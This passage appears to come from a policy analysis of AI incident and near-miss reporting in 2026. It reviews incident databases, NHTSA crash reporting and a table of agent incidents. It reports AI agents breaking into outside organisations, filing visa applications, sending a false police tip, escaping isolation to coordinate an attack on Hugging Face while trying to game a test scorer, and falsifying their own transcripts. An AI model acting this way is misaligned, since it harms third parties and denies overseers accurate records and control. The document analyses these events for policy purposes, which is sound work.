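The US government has moved more slowly. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who said the administration's new framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA partly filled this gap with voluntary practices, which call for developers to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But each developer has to work out its own criteria for a near miss, and NIST has left common severity scores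 for later. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed information sharing as future work.

The White House task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, and its recommendations are due by about 1 February 2027. In November it also urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This resembles a safe harbour, but it is mainly for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, not for developers whose agents escape their control. On 3 December, six companies agreed on dates for hiring outside auditors and setting up internal controls, but the milestones reported by CNA don't include a near-miss scheme.

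None of these channels has run long enough to show whether it prevents anything.

### What the news leaves out

The public collections are older and much larger. The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in March 2025, and by September 2026 the incident numbers on its front page had reached 1697. AIAAIC keeps a similar repository, and both accept submissions from the public. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for incidents and hazards. The MIT AI Incident Tracker mostly sorts existing entries from the AI Incident Database into MIT's risk categories.

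All four therefore depend heavily on journalists. A near miss gets into one of them only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and usually only if a journalist finds it interesting. Most near misses are never noticed or never made public. An agent that tries a password and fails leaves a line in a log, and the only people who can read the log work for companies with little reason to publicise the attempt.

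Uneven news coverage can make near misses look rarer than harm events when they are in fact more common. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as harm events, but half of the harm events reach the news and only one near miss in 100 does. A collection drawn from news reports would then contain five harm events for every near miss.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe further gaps in the AI Incident Database. Almost all its reports are in English, and a handful of people, mostly editors, each submitted hundreds of them. The number of reports about an incident is also a poor guide to how much attention it got. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing, or when they ran out of time.

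Since 2023, the database's editors have tried to get better information from companies by tagging official responses, in which a developer or deployer acknowledges an incident and ideally explains what went wrong. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports with this tag, which covered 48 incidents, and found that 97% weren't official responses. Most recorded the reactions of other people, such as victims and legislators, or a spokesperson's reply to a journalist. The few real ones included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. In these responses, the companies said they intended to learn from the incident but didn't explain what they had learned or would do differently.

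Knowing who was responsible didn't make a response much more likely either. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew the developer or the deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of incidents with a tagged response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people demanding action. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, for example, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and legislators took up the issue.

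Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is a good record of how society reacts to AI failures but a poor source of technical lessons. As an exception, they discuss a 2022 study in which Carl Macrae examined the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian and found 24 distinct sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the organisation's culture. He could do this because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings, whereas most AI incidents have no such investigation.

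### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The longest-running mandatory reporting scheme for AI also covers cars. In June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Its Standing General Order covers cars that drive themselves, such as robotaxis, and cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on within the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed control back at the last moment.

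NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025:

| | Original order | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day after the company learns of the crash | Five days |
| Driver assistance | Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a pedestrian or cyclist involved, or a car towed away | The same, but a tow alone no longer counts |
| Self-driving cars, minor crashes | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000 |

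The order covers crashes, so it excludes near misses in the strict sense, such as a car braking just in time. But its reporting threshold for self-driving cars is so low that it includes many bumps and scrapes that could have been worse.

Companies have reported far more crashes under the order than the news did. In the order's first ten months or so, they reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. The largest group of Tesla crashes that Richards and colleagues describe in the AI Incident Database has 41 crashes, from all years up to March 2025. Relying on newspapers would probably miss many of the 273 because they were too minor to be covered.

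The figures don't show that Teslas are more dangerous than other cars. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they send crash data back automatically, whereas some manufacturers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The data collected under the order also exclude miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

Tesla's data had a large gap too. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it explained that Tesla mostly received data from crashes that set off an airbag or similar device. Only 18% of crashes that police record set off an airbag, so a company that relies on such data can report every crash it knows about and still miss most crashes.

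Other companies reported crashes incompletely or late. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

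The reports have still led to fixes. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's robotaxis after learning of 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains that injured nobody. Waymo changed its software and in May 2025 recalled about 1,200 vehicles to make the fix official. This is close to what advocates of near-miss reporting hope for, because a similar collision with a person could have caused injury, and it happened under a mandatory scheme with penalties.

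No one knows whether the order has reduced injuries, for the same reason as in aviation. It applied to the whole country at once, while the cars, the software and the number of robotaxis were all changing. Researchers at Waymo used the crash reports to compare its robotaxis with human drivers and found that the robotaxis had fewer injury crashes, but this comparison doesn't measure the order's effect.

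Two features of crash reporting for self-driving cars would be hard to copy for AI agents. First, a crash leaves physical damage and often has a witness, while an agent can leave a server unchanged. Second, regulators can check a company's account against other evidence. When Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, San Francisco's streets had cameras and bystanders, and the regulator obtained the video.

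### The agent incidents of 2026

The known incidents of 2026 involved no comparable order. The table lists six of them, all from tests or training. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August technical report. Those for the three outside organisations come from Anthropic's disclosure, as Anadolu Agency reported it. The delays of 84 days, 72 days and about four months come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece by an executive at a security company.

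| Event | When it happened | How others learned of it | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Harm event |
| A Google model got into an outside organisation | May | It became known in about September | About four months | Harm event |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications | May to August | Anthropic told the government, and disclosed it in October | Up to five months | Near miss |
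| An OpenAI agent got into non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI noticed in August and told the government on 10 September | 84 days | Harm event, probably minor |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Three days, then four more | Harm event |
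| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October | 72 days | Near miss, if the police didn't act on it |

The last column counts unauthorised access to another organisation's systems as harm. If only injuries and large financial losses counted, all six incidents would be near misses, and the year's most alarming AI incidents would be classed as harmless.

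Disclosure was fastest when the victim noticed the incident first. Hugging Face had every reason to watch its own servers, and it published its findings within days, before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the developer had to find the event in its own records, which took weeks or months. Other disclosures came only after independent researchers had found the incident, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. GovAI adds government evaluators to the list of those who have made incidents public. Mandatory reporting isn't on that list, although several jurisdictions already had it.

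California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold, even though OpenAI has its headquarters in the state. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress proposed independent security audits and a power to halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

The table also covers only a small part of what happened. Parnes counts about 30 disclosed cases, while developers and outside specialists were investigating tens of thousands. Even if the total was only 10,000, the public has heard of about one in 330. Many of the rest may not be worth publishing, but outsiders can't check how many.

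### What METR's investigation added

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest public account of any of these events. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days to find out what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done and why. No law required OpenAI to let them in. METR took no payment but accepted free use of models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

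They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigation's most useful result was METR's finding that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to want to understand how a cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had first reported that they broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't built that check.

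The two explanations call for different fixes. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI could store them somewhere safer. If they were trying to pass an impossible test, removing the impossible tasks and giving agents credit for reporting one would help more. A public statement written in the first week would have pointed other developers towards the less useful fix.

METR also found that agents had worked on ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale. This matters for any reporting scheme, because investigators rely on those records. It also makes California's view less obviously right, since SB 53's clause on deception can apply even when nobody is harmed. The officials may well be right, though, because the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer and it isn't clear that this materially increased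 the risk of a catastrophe. The question could be debated only after somebody outside the company had read the transcripts.

METR acknowledges serious limits to its investigation. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". METR also says that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

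Access improved as the work went on. METR's staff planned one two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions about how it had selected the data, and then a third time to give them a more complete set of transcripts. An investigator who visited only once would have worked from the less complete transcripts and might not have known it.

### Would an earlier report have helped?

The argument that an earlier warning could have helped is that similar incidents kept happening. Anthropic's tests had been reaching real organisations since April, a Google test did so in May, and an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal in June. Anthropic's intrusions came from wrongly configured tests. If developers had received a short warning in May to check what their test agents could reach, the check would have taken each of them little effort, and OpenAI didn't start the runs that led to the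 Hugging Face attack until 7 July.

Such a warning could plausibly have prevented at least some of the damage, but it might not have stopped that attack. A developer that checked its agents' access to the internet might not have asked whether they could reach each other, or whether some of their tasks were impossible. The earlier incidents at OpenAI that METR could not examine may have been closer to what happened in July, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell. If they were, a report on them would have been far more useful than one from Anthropic.

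The visa applications are a stronger case. If somebody at Anthropic had noticed the first one in May and stopped the test from reaching the live website, the model couldn't have filed any in August. If Anthropic had also checked which other public forms its agents could submit, it might have prevented the false police tip in July. This would have required only a report from one team to another, not a regulator or an industry exchange.

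A warning about Anthropic's first known intrusion probably would not have helped Google. The intrusion came only weeks earlier, which left hardly any time to find the cause, write the warning and act on it.

Some evidence also suggests that one report leads people to find other incidents, since the Hugging Face attack led to the discoveries at other developers that Matias and Zhang mention. If Anthropic had published a report in May, OpenAI might have searched its records two months sooner. But a public break-in at a well-known company prompted that search. A confidential bulletin about a failed login elsewhere would probably not have persuaded anyone to go through 50 petabytes of data.

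One reason to doubt that a reporting deadline would have helped is that people can't report what they haven't noticed. The Medicare access happened 19 days before OpenAI began the July runs, but OpenAI took at least 44 days to find it, so no deadline could have produced a warning before those runs. An earlier report could still have helped the Australian government, which went 84 days without knowing that it should check its portal.

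Knowing about a problem didn't always stop it either. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, and in August one of its models was still filing visa applications on a real State Department website during a test. Internet access may have been a deliberate part of that test, and filling in a form is very different from a break-in. Still, the example is discouraging because Anthropic had just published the lesson and didn't apply it widely enough to prevent the filings.

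There were some warnings before any of these disclosures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which had come out by late July, documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Some presumably happened before the attack on Hugging Face, and staff at the companies presumably knew about some of those. The companies may have lacked time and a reason to slow down more than they lacked information. In September, OpenAI said that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A company that already believes this and is racing several others may agree with another near-miss report and still not delay its next training run.
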